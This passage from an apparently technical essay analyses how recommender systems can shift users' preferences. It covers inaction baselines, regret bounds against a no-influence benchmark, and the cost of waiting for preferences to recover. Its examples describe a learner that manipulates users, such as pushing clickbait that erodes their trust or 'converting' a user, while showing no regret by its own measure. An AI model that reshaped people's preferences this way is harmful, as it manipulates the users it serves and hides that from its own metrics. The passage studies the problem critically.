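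Several of these objectives depend on the inaction baseline, but it isn't always clear what inaction means. A chatbot can stay silent, but a recommender has to show users something. The baseline could be a random selection, the newest posts, the most popular posts, or life without the platform, and each might affect people's preferences differently.

In the clickbait example, the system must show either news or clickbait. Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by users' votes would probably show it by default, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, users would lose their trust under "inaction". A system that showed them only news would then count as influencing them, and to follow the rule against influence, it would have to make them lose their trust.

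Carroll and colleagues think the baseline is still useful for theoretical analysis. They recommend more caution about influence where the baseline is especially hard to define. This seems sensible, but it doesn't settle which baseline a designer should use.

### A regret bound with an inaction benchmark

Regret can use the same baseline. Let r⁰_t(a) be the reward for action a at time t under the preferences that the person would have had if the system had always done nothing. One could then define regret as

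sum over t of [ max_a r⁰_t(a) − r⁰_t(a_t) ]

and the variation budget V⁰ as a limit on the total change in r⁰ over the run. This budget counts only outside drift. Bob's preferences don't drift by themselves, so V⁰ can be zero, and a system that always influences him has a regret of 110 per step.

The bounds from Besbes and colleagues and from Cheung and colleagues use the rewards that actually occurred, and their budgets cover all the variation in those rewards. If the agent causes no change, these are the same rewards that would have occurred if it had done nothing. Dean and Morgenstern's bound for keeping a user's taste close to its starting point is nearer to an inaction benchmark. In their model, tastes change only when the system recommends something, so a user who received no recommendations would keep their initial taste. Their bound doesn't cover tastes that also drift from outside.

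If the learner could observe r⁰_t(a_t) with only random noise added, the restart bound would apply directly with V⁰ as the budget, because the agent's actions can't affect r⁰. But a learner that has converted Bob sees only influenced Bob's ratings. It could settle on constant influence and have no external regret, while its regret against the inaction baseline grew at every step. A bound on that regret would therefore have to assume that the learner can somehow find out what people would have thought without its influence.

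One source could be a comparison group that doesn't use the system. Its members would have to resemble the users and rate the system's actions without experiencing them, because experiencing them might change their preferences too.

Another possible assumption is that a person's preferences return to the inaction baseline after m steps without influence. The learner could then wait m steps before each test of an action, so that the rating reflects the baseline preferences.

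A rough calculation shows what this would cost. (It is a sketch, not a published theorem.) The learner divides the run into blocks of Δ steps and tests each of K actions n times in every block, then uses the best one for the rest of the block. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret has three main parts:

- about K × n × (m + 1) per block from the tests and the waiting,
- about Δ/√n per block from errors in the estimates,
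- about Δ × V⁰ over the whole run from outside drift.

With the best choice of n and Δ, the total is about

(K × (m + 1) × V⁰)^(1/4) × T^(3/4),

before constants and logarithms. For a million steps, two actions and a V⁰ of 10, this gives:

| Recovery time m | Regret | Per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 80,000 | 0.08 |
| 100 steps | 212,000 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 steps | 669,000 | 0.67 |

The corresponding figure for outside drift alone is 27,000. If people never recover, this method gives no guarantee, because the first test of an action might change them permanently.

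A learner with low regret by this standard could still serve people badly. The clickbait user would keep getting clickbait, because the benchmark uses the ratings of someone who never lost trust in the recommendations.
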